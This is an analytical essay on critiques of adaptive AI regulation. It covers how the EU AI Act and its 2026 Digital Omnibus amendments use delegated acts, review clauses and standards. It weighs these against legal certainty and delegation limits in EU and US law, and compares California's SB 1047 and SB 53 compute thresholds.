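# Critiques of adaptive AI regulation: legal certainty, legitimacy, delegation and capture

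## How AI laws are built to be revised

In adaptive regulation, the legislature writes the procedure for revising a law into the law itself. The law may let an agency change parts of the text, require a review by a set date, include an expiry date, or leave technical detail to standards and codes that their authors can rewrite. The European Union's AI Act uses most of these methods. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few practices, applies its main safety and documentation duties to "high-risk" systems such as those for hiring or policing, imposes transparency duties on some others, and leaves most of the rest alone.

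### Why legislators want rules that can change

The usual reason for designing AI laws to be revised is that technology changes faster than legislatures can act. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from the Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University, breaks the difficulty into four parts. Regulators know little about a new technology when they first make rules for it. The technology keeps changing afterward. It may carry extreme risks or opportunities. The people who use or build it may respond to a rule by evading it or campaigning against it. The paper recommends adaptive regulation as the default, mainly because it lets regulators learn as they go.

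An older approach is to write the law so broadly that it never needs changing. Schrepel (2026), in *Adaptive Regulation*, an article in the European Journal of Risk Regulation, uses the AI Act's drafting history to show the limits of this approach. The draft that the Commission, the EU's executive, circulated in April 2021 avoided naming particular techniques and based each AI system's duties on its intended purpose, such as healthcare, education or law enforcement. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a model with no single purpose. The model could help with a diagnosis (high risk), write a poem (low risk) or produce software code (risk depending on the software), so even a broad reading of "intended purpose" could not settle which duties applied. Schrepel credits Parliament with fixing this by adding Chapter V, which regulates general-purpose models by their capabilities,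 whatever their use.

Schrepel adds that this worked only because the Act was still a draft, and that a law adopted before November 2022 would have "ossified". That is probably too strong, since a legislature can always amend its own law, and the EU has since done so quickly. The Commission proposed the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and they signed it on 8 July. It amended the AI Act before most of the high-risk rules applied, and postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Postponing duties is easier than designing a new chapter, but the ordinary legislative route took less than eight months, which is some evidence against the claim that only the faster tools can keep up.

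### Delegated acts

A delegated act is a measure by which the Commission supplements or amends non-essential parts of a law. The basic political choices, known in EU law as essential elements, stay with Parliament and Council, and lawyers argue about where the line runs. In the AI Act the power is wide. Recital 173, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, lists what the Commission may amend:

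- the list of high-risk systems, and the conditions under which a listed system escapes the label;
- the documentation that providers must keep;
- the procedures for checking that a system complies;
- the thresholds and criteria that single out the most capable general-purpose models.

The Commission consults national experts, drafts the act and notifies it to the European Parliament and Council. Under Article 97 of the Act, as amended by the Omnibus, they then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If neither objects, the new text becomes law, but if the Commission never drafts an act, the old text stands. Parliament or Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts, although acts already in force remain valid.

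The Act limits the Commission's power to change the high-risk list. The Commission may add a use only if it falls within one of eight areas already in the Act, such as employment or border control, and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area would require new legislation. The Commission may remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, provided that removal does not lower the overall level of protection.

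The law gives less guidance on revising the compute threshold. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). This presumption leads to classification as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Commission must amend the figure "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but Article 51 sets no date or formula for doing so. Even if the figure stays the same, the rule can become stricter for some firms and looser for others at the same time. Cheaper computing brings more developers over the threshold, while better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computation and stay below it.

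The Commission can also adopt implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying a law but cannot amend it. One typical use is to create a standard template.

### Review clauses

A review clause requires an authority to assess a law by a set date and, in some cases, to propose changes. The law stays in force during the review, and remains unchanged if the review leads to nothing.

Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to review the law on several schedules. Every year, it must assess whether to amend the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must report on the eight high-risk areas, on which systems need transparency measures, and on how well supervision works. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the Act as a whole. It must also make one-off assessments of the AI Office (the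 Commission's own AI regulator) by August 2028 and of enforcement by August 2031. The Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", and decides for itself whether they are.

The first annual review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), is dated 20 May 2026, nearly 22 months after the Act entered into force. The Commission questioned member states through the AI Board and received 547 responses to a consultation in June and July 2025. It also sorted 3,791 incidents from a database that the OECD compiles largely from media reports, and about 30 per cent of them merited a closer look. The incidents ran from January 2024 to May 2025, so the newest were a year old when the report came out.

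The annual review identified one potential gap. None of the Act's bans covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. Other concerns were listed for monitoring, including chatbots that offer mental-health support, most of which fit none of the listed high-risk uses. Most of the member states taking part saw no need to change the bans, and many said the same of the high-risk list. They had little evidence to go on, because the bans had applied only since February 2025, no authority could yet enforce them, and the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

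The Commission cannot fill a gap in the list of bans by delegated act, because only the legislature may amend the list. Parliament and Council did so through the Omnibus, and the new bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The two institutions were already negotiating the Omnibus when the report appeared, so it is hard to credit the review with the new bans.

### Sunset clauses

Under a sunset clause, a law or rule expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Those who want to keep the rule must therefore assemble a majority for it, whereas under a review clause the burden falls on those who want to change it. Whether this tends to weaken regulation is disputed.

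The AI Act's duties on companies have no expiry date. The closest it has to a sunset clause is the time limit on the Commission's delegated powers, most of which run for five years from 1 August 2024. Under a rule of "tacit" extension, which the European Parliament and Council kept in the Omnibus, these powers renew for another five years unless one of the two institutions opposes the extension at least three months before the period ends. The Commission must report on its use of the powers nine months before the period ends. The duty to carry out annual reviews would end if the powers lapsed.

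### Harmonised standards and codes of practice

Much of what a company does to comply with the AI Act will come from documents outside the Act, such as harmonised standards. These are technical standards that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The standards body can later revise the technical method but cannot change those legal requirements.

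If no standard arrives, the duty still applies, and companies have to work out for themselves how to meet it. The Commission can also issue its own "common specifications" to fill the gap. The standards, which are meant to keep the law current, were not ready in time for the high-risk rules, and neither were common specifications. The European Parliament and Council postponed those rules, citing this delay and the late appointment of national authorities.

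Codes of practice do a similar job for general-purpose models, with less legal weight. The AI Office can invite model providers and national authorities to help draft them, with support from academics, civil society and other companies. A provider may rely on a code to show that it meets its duties if the Commission has assessed the code as adequate, but a code carries no presumption of compliance. Before the Omnibus, the Commission could also approve a code by implementing act, which would have given the code general validity across the EU. Parliament and Council removed that step, reasoning that codes have limited legal effect, and the Commission now publishes its assessment instead. When a code is missing or out of date, the duties in the Act remain and providers must demonstrate compliance another way. If the Commission finds a code on labelling AI-generated content inadequate, it may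 write common rules itself.

### How eight EU laws compare

Most of the EU's recent digital laws include similar mechanisms for revision. Schrepel compared eight laws from 2022 to 2024 using 14 criteria in four groups. The laws were the AI Act, the Data Governance Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (on the financial sector's computer systems), the Chips Act, the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.

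| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Duty to collect data; real-time monitoring; machine-readable reporting |
| Triggers | Defined indicators; fixed review dates; whether review is mandatory |
| Means of change | Type of mechanism; areas open to delegated or implementing acts; which parts can change; whether rules can tighten, loosen or both |
| Learning | A body charged with proposing changes; who can start a revision; stakeholder input; impact assessment |

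Review dates are common, usually every three to five years. Real-time monitoring appears only in the Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms and search engines. In all eight laws, only the Commission can start a revision. National authorities and expert boards may advise it, and the AI Board may recommend changes to the bans and the high-risk list. Schrepel treats this monopoly as a design fault that creates a single point of failure. But much of it comes from the EU's treaties, which generally require legislation to begin with a Commission proposal and which the drafters of a digital law could not have changed.

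Only the Chips Act and the AI Act had indicators to guide revision. Schrepel's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (2025), a shorter essay on the same data, counts six laws that rely instead on phrases like "where appropriate". Even counting the AI Act as having indicators seems generous, because Article 112 lists subjects for the Commission to examine, such as fines, standards and the number of firms entering the market, but sets no value for any of them that would require a revision.

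The essay misstates two details of the AI Act. It describes the Commission as able to add high-risk uses but not remove them, although Article 7(3) allows removal. It also describes Article 112(10) as providing that the Commission "may" propose amendments, but the wording is "shall, if necessary". In the longer article, Schrepel scored the laws as written, so the results do not show how often anyone has used these powers, or for what purpose.

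*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) draws on Schrepel's work to place the AI Act among the EU's potentially most adaptive digital laws. The paper counts regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under official supervision, as another source of learning. But Schrepel's criteria rest on the assumption that a law is better the more readily it adapts.

Critics make four main objections to AI laws built to be revised. They argue that companies and citizens cannot plan around rules that keep changing, and that unelected bodies end up making choices that belong to legislatures. They also argue that the regulated industry gains influence over the updates, and that sunset clauses and reviews loosen rules more often than they tighten them.

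## Legal certainty when the rules keep changing

Legal certainty is the principle that people must be able to know what the law requires of them and plan accordingly. Critics object that a law designed to be revised cannot provide this, but the objection conflates several complaints. A company may be unable to tell what its duties are today. It may know its current duties but not when or how they will change. Or it may have spent money relying on the old rule and lose that money when the rule changes.

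The EU Court of Justice strictly requires that people be able to know precisely what a rule obliges them to do at present. In *Heinrich* (2009), airport staff in Vienna ordered a passenger off a plane for carrying tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The list of banned items was in an annex that had not appeared in the EU's Official Journal, so the Court held that the annex could not bind passengers.

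The Court is less strict about changes to rules. It has repeatedly held that businesses cannot count on the EU to leave a rule as it is, though it protects some people who relied on the old one. In *Mulder* (1988), a Dutch farmer had accepted an official premium for selling no milk for five years. New quotas were then based on production in a year when the farm had sold none, so it received no quota. The Court struck down the quota rules to the extent that they excluded such farmers, because the authorities had encouraged the farmer to stop selling milk. EU law therefore gives companies no general right to stable rules, and the objection to adaptive regulation mostly concerns whether it is good policy.

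### A start date that depended on a later decision

The start date of the AI Act's high-risk rules is a good test of the objection, because the Commission and the legislature handled the late standards differently. Under the 2024 text, the rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

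The Commission's proposal of November 2025 tied the start of the rules to a decision by the Commission itself. As the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026) shows in its marked-up text of the Act, the Commission would first confirm that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The rules would apply to stand-alone systems six months later and to AI in regulated products twelve months later. If the decision never came, or came too late to bring the start forward, the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

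The dates below show how the formula would have worked. The decision dates are invented.

| Date of the Commission's decision | Rules start for stand-alone systems | Rules start for AI in regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 February 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (latest date) | 1 July 2028 |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 (latest date) | 2 August 2028 (latest date) |

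A maker of hiring software would have had at least six months' warning. But a decision in August 2026 would have started the rules in February 2027, so the company's deadline could have fallen anywhere in a window of about ten months. To be safe, it would have had to prepare for the earliest date.

The formula would also have affected which systems the rules covered. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. Under the proposal, the cut-off for this exemption would have moved with the start date. Hiring software first sold on 1 October 2027 would have faced the full rules if the Commission had decided in February 2027, but not if it had decided in July. A company planning the launch in 2026 could not have known whether the software would be exempt.

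The condition in the Commission's draft recital was looser than the availability of harmonised standards, which is how EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, summarised it. The recital listed standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines as measures that the decision "may include", which seems to have left room for starting the rules on guidelines alone. Companies would have had to predict the Commission's judgement as well as the progress of the standards bodies.

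### Why Parliament and Council fixed the dates

The European Parliament and Council both replaced the conditional start with the two latest possible dates. The committee handling the file in Parliament wanted "predictability and legal certainty", according to *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, a report from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. The law firm Stevens & Bolton said the Council's dates were meant to give companies more legal certainty and time to prepare.

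National governments were more specific in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working paper that collects comments from 21 member states. Ireland called fixed extensions "essential to provide legal certainty for all stakeholders". Denmark also backed definitive deadlines, but noted that the draft postponed the official guidance along with the rules. It wanted the guidance published at least six months before the rules applied, since companies can do little with the extra time if they don't know how to comply.

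The final law partly addresses the Danish point. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to publish guidelines for AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules for those products start to apply. Guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the rules start to apply to stand-alone systems.

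Data protection authorities had also questioned the floating date. The European Data Protection Board brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted in January, they asked the legislature to assess whether a "moveable deadline" would undermine legal certainty, but did not answer the question themselves. Their main concern was that delaying the rules could harm fundamental rights, though they accepted that some reasons for delay were "at least partially objective". They also noted that a later cut-off would exempt more existing systems. They suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency, and asked everyone involved to keep any delay short.

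Fixing the dates removed the uncertainty but did not shorten the delay. The Commission's formula set the latest dates on which the rules could start to apply and allowed a decision to bring them forward. Those latest dates are now the only dates, so companies have a firm deadline and the longest preparation time the formula allowed, while people assessed by these systems have lost the chance of earlier protection if the standards arrived early.

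### Firms that had prepared on time

Legal certainty is an easy defence for choosing a fixed date over a floating one, but a harder one for moving a date that the law had already fixed. Members of the European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) presented the postponement as a way "to prevent legal uncertainty". The argument is that duties are unclear, whatever their start date, without standards, guidance or authorities to answer questions.

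In recital 40 of the law, the European Parliament and Council gave more practical reasons for the delay. They wrote that the missing standards and authorities put the effective application of the rules at risk, and could raise costs so much that keeping the original date was not justified. They mentioned legal certainty separately in the recital, when they told the Commission to have its support measures ready in time "to avoid further delays".

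Companies waited a long time to learn whether the delay would happen. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* explained during the negotiations that the original timetable would apply if the Omnibus had not passed by 2 August 2026. Parliament and Council signed it 25 days before that date. Finland had warned in the Council of the EU paper that adding new bans to the text would slow it down and reduce predictability, and that companies needed to know well before August. In the meantime, a careful company had to keep preparing for a deadline that it had good reason to think would be postponed.

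The late change hurt companies that had prepared for the original date. A provider that had hired staff and tested its systems for August 2026 had paid for this sixteen months earlier than necessary, while a competitor that had waited kept its money. Much of the early work is still useful because most of the duties have only been postponed, but some has lost its value because the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. Systems that only assist users, improve performance or automate a task no longer count as having a safety function, so a manufacturer that had prepared such a system for the high-risk rules may have done so unnecessarily.

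The legislature did protect other kinds of reliance. A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off may keep selling the same type and model without new certification, as long as the design stays the same. This spares companies from redesigning products already on sale, but it also rewards those that sell a first unit before the deadline and then avoid significant changes. The data protection authorities had objected to exempting existing systems as early as 2021. Their objection has force because people exposed to an old system get less protection than those exposed to a new one for as long as the old design remains in use.

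Relying on a proposal is riskier than relying on a law. The Commission had proposed giving existing generative AI systems until 2 February 2027 to mark their output as AI-generated. Parliament and Council allowed four months from 2 August 2026, until 2 December 2026, so anyone who had planned around the proposed date lost two months.

### Why firms may invest too little

Uncertainty about a rule's future can also change how companies comply with it. Suppose a company can meet a duty by paying people €100,000 a year to check its system's decisions, or by rebuilding the system once for €300,000, which makes the checks unnecessary. Ignoring interest, the rebuild pays off if the duty lasts more than three years. If the duty expires after two years and the company expects no renewal, it will choose the manual checks, even if the rebuild would protect people better. If the company is unsure whether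 the duty will be renewed, the case for rebuilding weakens as renewal seems less likely.

The US legal scholar Jacob Gersen discusses this problem in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), although he is broadly sympathetic to laws that expire. Rebecca Kysar, who has written on expiring US tax provisions, is more critical, partly because they make planning harder. Their arguments apply most directly to sunset clauses and less to review clauses, which give companies more reason to invest.

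A postponement can have a similar effect, even on duties with no expiry date. A company that saw the first deadline move may reasonably think the next one might move too. If many companies wait for that reason, many will be unprepared when the date approaches, and their lack of preparation becomes an argument for another delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the high-risk rules excessive and the Omnibus mostly cosmetic, saying that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". This view gives companies some reason to expect further change, because the fixed dates may move again if many legislators come to share it.

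### The cost of keeping up

Each revision costs companies money even when it reduces their duties, because someone has to read it, work out whether it applies and change internal procedures. Much of this cost does not depend on company size. If legal advice on an amendment costs €20,000, a company of ten pays €2,000 per employee and a company of 10,000 pays €2. Frequent change therefore tends to favour large companies, even when its stated purpose is to help small ones.

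The duty to train staff in AI shows how many changes a company may have to follow. From February 2025, the Act required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and the member states to "encourage" such training. The EDPB and EDPS wanted to keep the original duty and add official guidance, while Estonia suggested that governments should help companies train their staff instead of taking over the task. Parliament and Council finally agreed on a lighter duty for companies, partly because the old one weighed most on smaller firms. Companies must now take measures that support the development of their staff's knowledge. A small company that had dropped its training programme when the Commission made its proposal would have broken the law then in force, and would have needed some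 kind of programme again afterwards.

The European Parliament and Council also extended several of the Act's concessions for small companies to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the small-business category. This eases the jump in duties when a company grows, but companies still have to find out what has changed.

### Making change predictable

Defenders of adaptive regulation can reply that a rule may change and still be predictable. A law can name a public event and a fixed notice period. For example, the duties could start twelve months after the Official Journal lists the last standard that companies need. Companies wouldn't know the date at first, but they could all watch for the same event and would get the same warning. The Commission's formula had a notice period but no public event, because the start depended on the Commission's own view of what was adequate. The rejection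 of that formula counts against discretionary triggers more than against triggers in general.

Even a well-chosen trigger leaves companies dependent on how fast a standards body works, which matters to a manufacturer that has to schedule products years ahead. A fixed date avoids this, but if the standards are late again, the high-risk rules will apply without them in December 2027 unless the legislature postpones them again. The best choice depends on what companies most need to know. For a start date, it seems better to fix the day and require guidance well before then. For a technical figure that becomes outdated, such as a computing threshold, a published formula for updating it would tell companies more than a power to amend it "when necessary".

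Leaving rules unchanged can also reduce legal certainty. Parliament and Council changed the definition of a safety component because providers could not tell from the old one whether their systems were covered. The revision made present duties clearer but disrupted anyone who had already settled on a reading of the old text.

The legal scholar Stefan Larsson and co-authors reply that broad wording that never changes can be just as uncertain. For example, the Omnibus's ban on non-consensual intimate images reaches some general image generators if they lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the misuse. As filters improve, a provider may have to do more to comply, even though the law's wording hasn't changed. The provider gets no notice period, and no official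 text specifies when its old filter stopped being adequate. An amendable list of required safeguards would go out of date sooner, but a company could at least check its product against the list.

### Leaving adaptation to the courts

An alternative is to avoid most AI-specific rules and let courts apply general law, such as negligence, contract or discrimination law. *Law Proofing the Future* defends this approach on the ground that courts adapt the law with less disruption. Courts change the law in small steps, based on the facts of real disputes, and have to explain how each decision fits with earlier ones. Companies do not have to keep up with frequent amendments, and the general duty to take reasonable care does not need to be rewritten when a new kind of model appears.

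This approach provides stability but poor advance notice. A company may learn what reasonable care required only when it loses a case about something it did years before. In all but exceptional cases, the EU Court of Justice treats its interpretation of a rule as having applied since the rule took effect. A legislature can announce a new duty, allow time to prepare and exempt products already on sale, but a court deciding who pays for an injury has much less room to do so.

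Courts also depend on someone bringing a case. A person hurt by a faulty machine usually knows about the injury and may sue, but a job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved. Courts may therefore get few chances to work out what the employer should have done.

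## Who may change the rules

Which uses of AI are dangerous enough to regulate is partly a political question. Testing can show how often a hiring program wrongly rejects qualified applicants, but not how many wrong rejections society should accept in return for cheaper recruitment. Critics of adaptive regulation want elected legislators to settle such questions, because letting an agency rewrite the list of regulated uses gives part of the choice to officials voters cannot remove.

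Both the EU and the United States let the legislature delegate the power to change rules, within limits. The limit depends mainly on what kind of choice the legislature delegates in the EU, and on how much guidance it gives the delegate in the United States.

### What the EU legislature must decide itself

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits delegated acts to a law's "non-essential elements" and requires the law to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegated power. The treaty does not list the essential elements, so the EU courts have identified them case by case.

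In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the Court of Justice annulled rules on border patrols at sea that the Council had adopted under powers given to it by an earlier law. The rules allowed guards to search ships, detain people on board and take them to another country. The Court held that giving guards these powers involved political choices and interfered so heavily with fundamental rights that the legislature had to make the decision.

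A technical detail can also be an essential element of a law, which the Commission may not change. An EU law required energy labels to show how much electricity an appliance consumes in use, but the Commission based its label for vacuum cleaners on tests with an empty bag. The manufacturer Dyson challenged the label. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that information on consumption in use was an essential element of the law, and the EU's General Court annulled the label rules the next year.

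Critics of the AI Act can cite these cases, because the high-risk list determines who gets the Act's main protections against discrimination by software. Defenders can answer that Parliament and Council chose the eight areas and the level of risk themselves, and left the Commission to find the uses that match. That answer works only if the conditions in the Act constrain the Commission.

### Adding a high-risk use and removing one

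Article 7 of the Act, *Amendments to Annex III*, gives the Commission 11 criteria for judging risk. They include how far a system acts on its own, whether people can opt out of its decisions, whether those people depend on whoever uses the system, and how much good the system does. The Act does not rank or weight the criteria. Weighing a benefit to society against harm to a vulnerable group is the kind of judgement that critics call political.

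The conditions for adding a use differ from those for removing one:

| | Adding a use | Removing a use |
|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | At least equal to the risk from uses already listed | No longer any significant risk |
| Further condition | Falls within one of the eight areas | Removal does not lower the overall level of protection under EU law |

Some uses would meet neither risk test. Suppose officials could score risk from 0 to 10, the least risky use on the list scored 6, and risk became significant at 3. The Commission could not add a use that scored 4, or remove it if it was already listed. The list that Parliament and Council wrote therefore matters a lot, which should reassure critics. The words "no longer" also suggest that the Commission needs a change in the facts, such as better safeguards, and cannot drop a use just because it disagrees with the legislature's original view.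 But the Act does not specify whether a new use must be as risky as the least risky one on the list or as a typical one, and many decisions could depend on that.

The Commission can also loosen the rules without changing the list. Under Article 6, it may add new conditions under which a listed system is not classed as high-risk, if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that such systems pose no significant risk. These additions may not lower the overall level of protection.

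### How Parliament and Council keep control

The European Commission's *Article 97*, an official page with the text as amended in July 2026, sets out the procedure for all these changes. The Commission consults national experts but need not follow their advice. Under the Omnibus, Parliament and Council should receive the documents at the same time as those experts and may send their own experts to the meetings.

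Either institution can then block the act during the objection period. Under the treaty, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. If 350 members of Parliament voted to object and 200 voted against objecting, the act would still take effect. Neither institution can amend the draft, so members who dislike one line must accept or reject the whole act.

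Revoking the power itself takes the same majorities. Earlier acts stay in force, so if Parliament revoked the power because of a bad change, reversing that change would still require new legislation, which the Commission would have to propose.

The timing of the five-year renewal makes it a weak check. Most of the powers renew automatically on 1 August 2029 unless Parliament or Council opposes the extension by about 1 May 2029. The Commission must report on the powers by about 1 November 2028. By then, the high-risk rules will have applied to hiring software for 11 months and to AI in regulated products for three months. The Commission's first evaluation of the whole Act is due on 2 August 2029, a day after the renewal date. Parliament and Council may therefore have to decide with little evidence.

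### New powers from the Omnibus

The European Parliament and Council gave the Commission three new powers to adopt delegated acts. The least contentious lets it update a list of codes that specify which types of AI system an inspection body may assess. The Commission can also limit the AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products where product law already gives equal or better protection. It must adopt delegated acts to do this by 2 August 2027, and they may limit most of the Act's core duties, including those on risk management, data quality and human oversight.

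It is debatable whether this stays within the essential-elements limit. In *Parliament v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a power to "supplement" a law lets the Commission fill in details, but not change what the legislature laid down. The new Article 2(13) uses "supplement", while recital 45 of the Omnibus describes the same power as one to "amend". Limiting a duty looks more like amending it. The Commission's best defence is that Parliament and Council themselves wrote that the duties "may be limited", so its acts only identify where this applies.

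It is also hard to treat the question of whether two laws protect people equally as a technical one. Product laws mostly aim to prevent injury, while the AI Act also aims to prevent discrimination. Article 2(13) forbids any reduction in the "overall level of protection", but recital 5 leaves out the word "overall". If only the overall level counts, the Commission might accept weaker checks for bias in return for stricter safety tests. That would be a political choice, and Parliament and Council should reject any act that makes such a trade.

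Parliament and Council also exempted machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law through delegated acts, which must apply by 2 August 2028. The acts must reflect the relevant AI Act rules on system design, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. This power is easier to defend under Article 290 because the legislature has already written the rules that the acts must reflect, although words like "relevant" and "reflected" leave the Commission some discretion.

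But political control is weaker. Parliament and Council have two months to object, extendable by two, instead of three months extendable by three. When Parliament blocks a change to the high-risk list, the old list stays in force. But if it blocked the machinery act, there would be no AI requirements to fall back on, only the machinery law's general safety rules. Members who thought the Commission's draft too weak might vote for it anyway to avoid that gap.

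### Approving codes without a vote

The Omnibus also ended the Commission's power to approve codes of practice through implementing acts, which a committee of national representatives could block by a qualified majority. The Commission now publishes an assessment instead. It must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states also sit, but the Board cannot block the assessment.

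The Commission can no longer make a code valid across the EU, but governments have also lost their vote on codes. They still get a vote on rules for labelling AI-generated content if the Commission finds the code inadequate and writes common rules instead. This is rather odd, because governments can block rules that the Commission writes itself but not its approval of a code that companies helped to draft.

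An approval may also be harder to challenge in court if it takes the form of a published assessment rather than an implementing act. The EU courts review only measures with legal effects, which an implementing act clearly has. A published assessment might have them too, because providers may rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, but a challenger would first have to argue that it does. Publication at least gives Parliament, companies and the public some reasoning to criticise.

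### The limits on delegation in the United States

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress alone. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may leave decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The statute must make clear what policy the agency should pursue and where its authority ends, and must give more guidance when the agency's decisions affect the whole economy. The Supreme Court has struck down only two statutes on this ground, both in 1935. A Harvard Law Review comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), calls the doctrine "remarkably lax".

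The ruling discussed in that comment, the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), matters for adaptive rules because Congress had designed the statute at issue to change with technology. Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress described the subsidised service as an "evolving level" and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to redefine it periodically. The challengers argued that this let the agency redefine the programme as it liked. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the FCC could still fund only services that were essential, affordable and widely used. The majority added that a programme limited to landlines would have become obsolete.

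Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in dissent that the ruling "defies the Constitution's command" against transferring legislative power, as quoted in E&E News' *Supreme Court upholds agency power*. The Court has since shown little interest in the issue. On 22 June 2026 it declined to hear a claim that Congress had given the Environmental Protection Agency too much authority over refrigerants, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026).

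A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argues that other doctrines now do more to restrain agencies. Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what power Congress granted. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Court used this doctrine in 2022 to stop the EPA from relying on a general clause on emissions to force power companies away from coal.

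The future of the major questions doctrine is less certain after the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Six justices held that a power to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let the President impose tariffs, but only three of them relied on the doctrine. The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine may matter less than it seemed to. His conclusion may understate its importance for domestic regulation. The government sought exceptions to the doctrine for emergencies and foreign affairs, and the main dissent supported the foreign affairs exception, but neither would help an agency that regulates American AI developers in ordinary times.

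### Letting an agency reset a compute threshold

Suppose Congress required developers to report safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each year an agency would reset that threshold so that the requirement covered models capable of helping to cause mass casualties. The agency would have to consider test results, progress in algorithms and the cost of compliance.

This statute would probably pass the intelligible-principle test, because it states a goal, lists what the agency must consider, and lets the agency change only one number. Congress would not have to set a minimum or maximum for that number. In the FCC case, the challengers wanted a numerical cap on how much money the agency could raise, and the Court rejected that argument because a very high cap, such as $5 trillion, would not restrain the agency.

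The agency could still lose in court over how it used the power. If it counted the computing that a finished model uses to answer questions as "training", judges would decide for themselves whether the word covered this. If it cut the threshold a thousandfold and brought in large numbers of ordinary software firms, those firms could argue that Congress had never clearly authorised such a broad regime. An agency with no AI statute would have a much weaker case if it tried to license models under an old law on unfair business practices.

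Congress could not adopt whatever figure an industry body chose. A private body may recommend a number, but a government agency must make the final decision. In the FCC case, the Court held that an agency's approval counts "regardless of how freely given". It then sent several cases about private regulators, including disputes over a federal horse-racing law, back to lower courts, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

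Another ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, bears on the complaint that voters cannot remove the officials. In June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the rule that the President could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. The majority reasoned that officials whom the President can remove stay accountable to the President, "and the President to the people" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2026). In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to reach most similar commissions that issue binding rules. A federal AI agency would therefore probably answer to an elected President. That meets part of the democratic objection, but the threshold could then move after every election.

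### Who could change the definitions in California

California's SB 1047 and SB 53 set the same initial computing-power threshold but gave different people the right to change it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered at first | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, at a cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million |
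| Yearly task, from 1 January 2027 at the latest | A state agency issues new compute thresholds | The Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions |
| Who makes the change | The agency, with the approval of a nine-member board | The legislature |

SB 1047 would have let the agency change the compute threshold but fixed the cost threshold in statute. A new model that cost $50 million to train would therefore have been exempt, however low the agency set the compute threshold. Newsom's main complaint was that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. The agency's yearly updates could not have fixed this, because only the legislature could lower the cost threshold.

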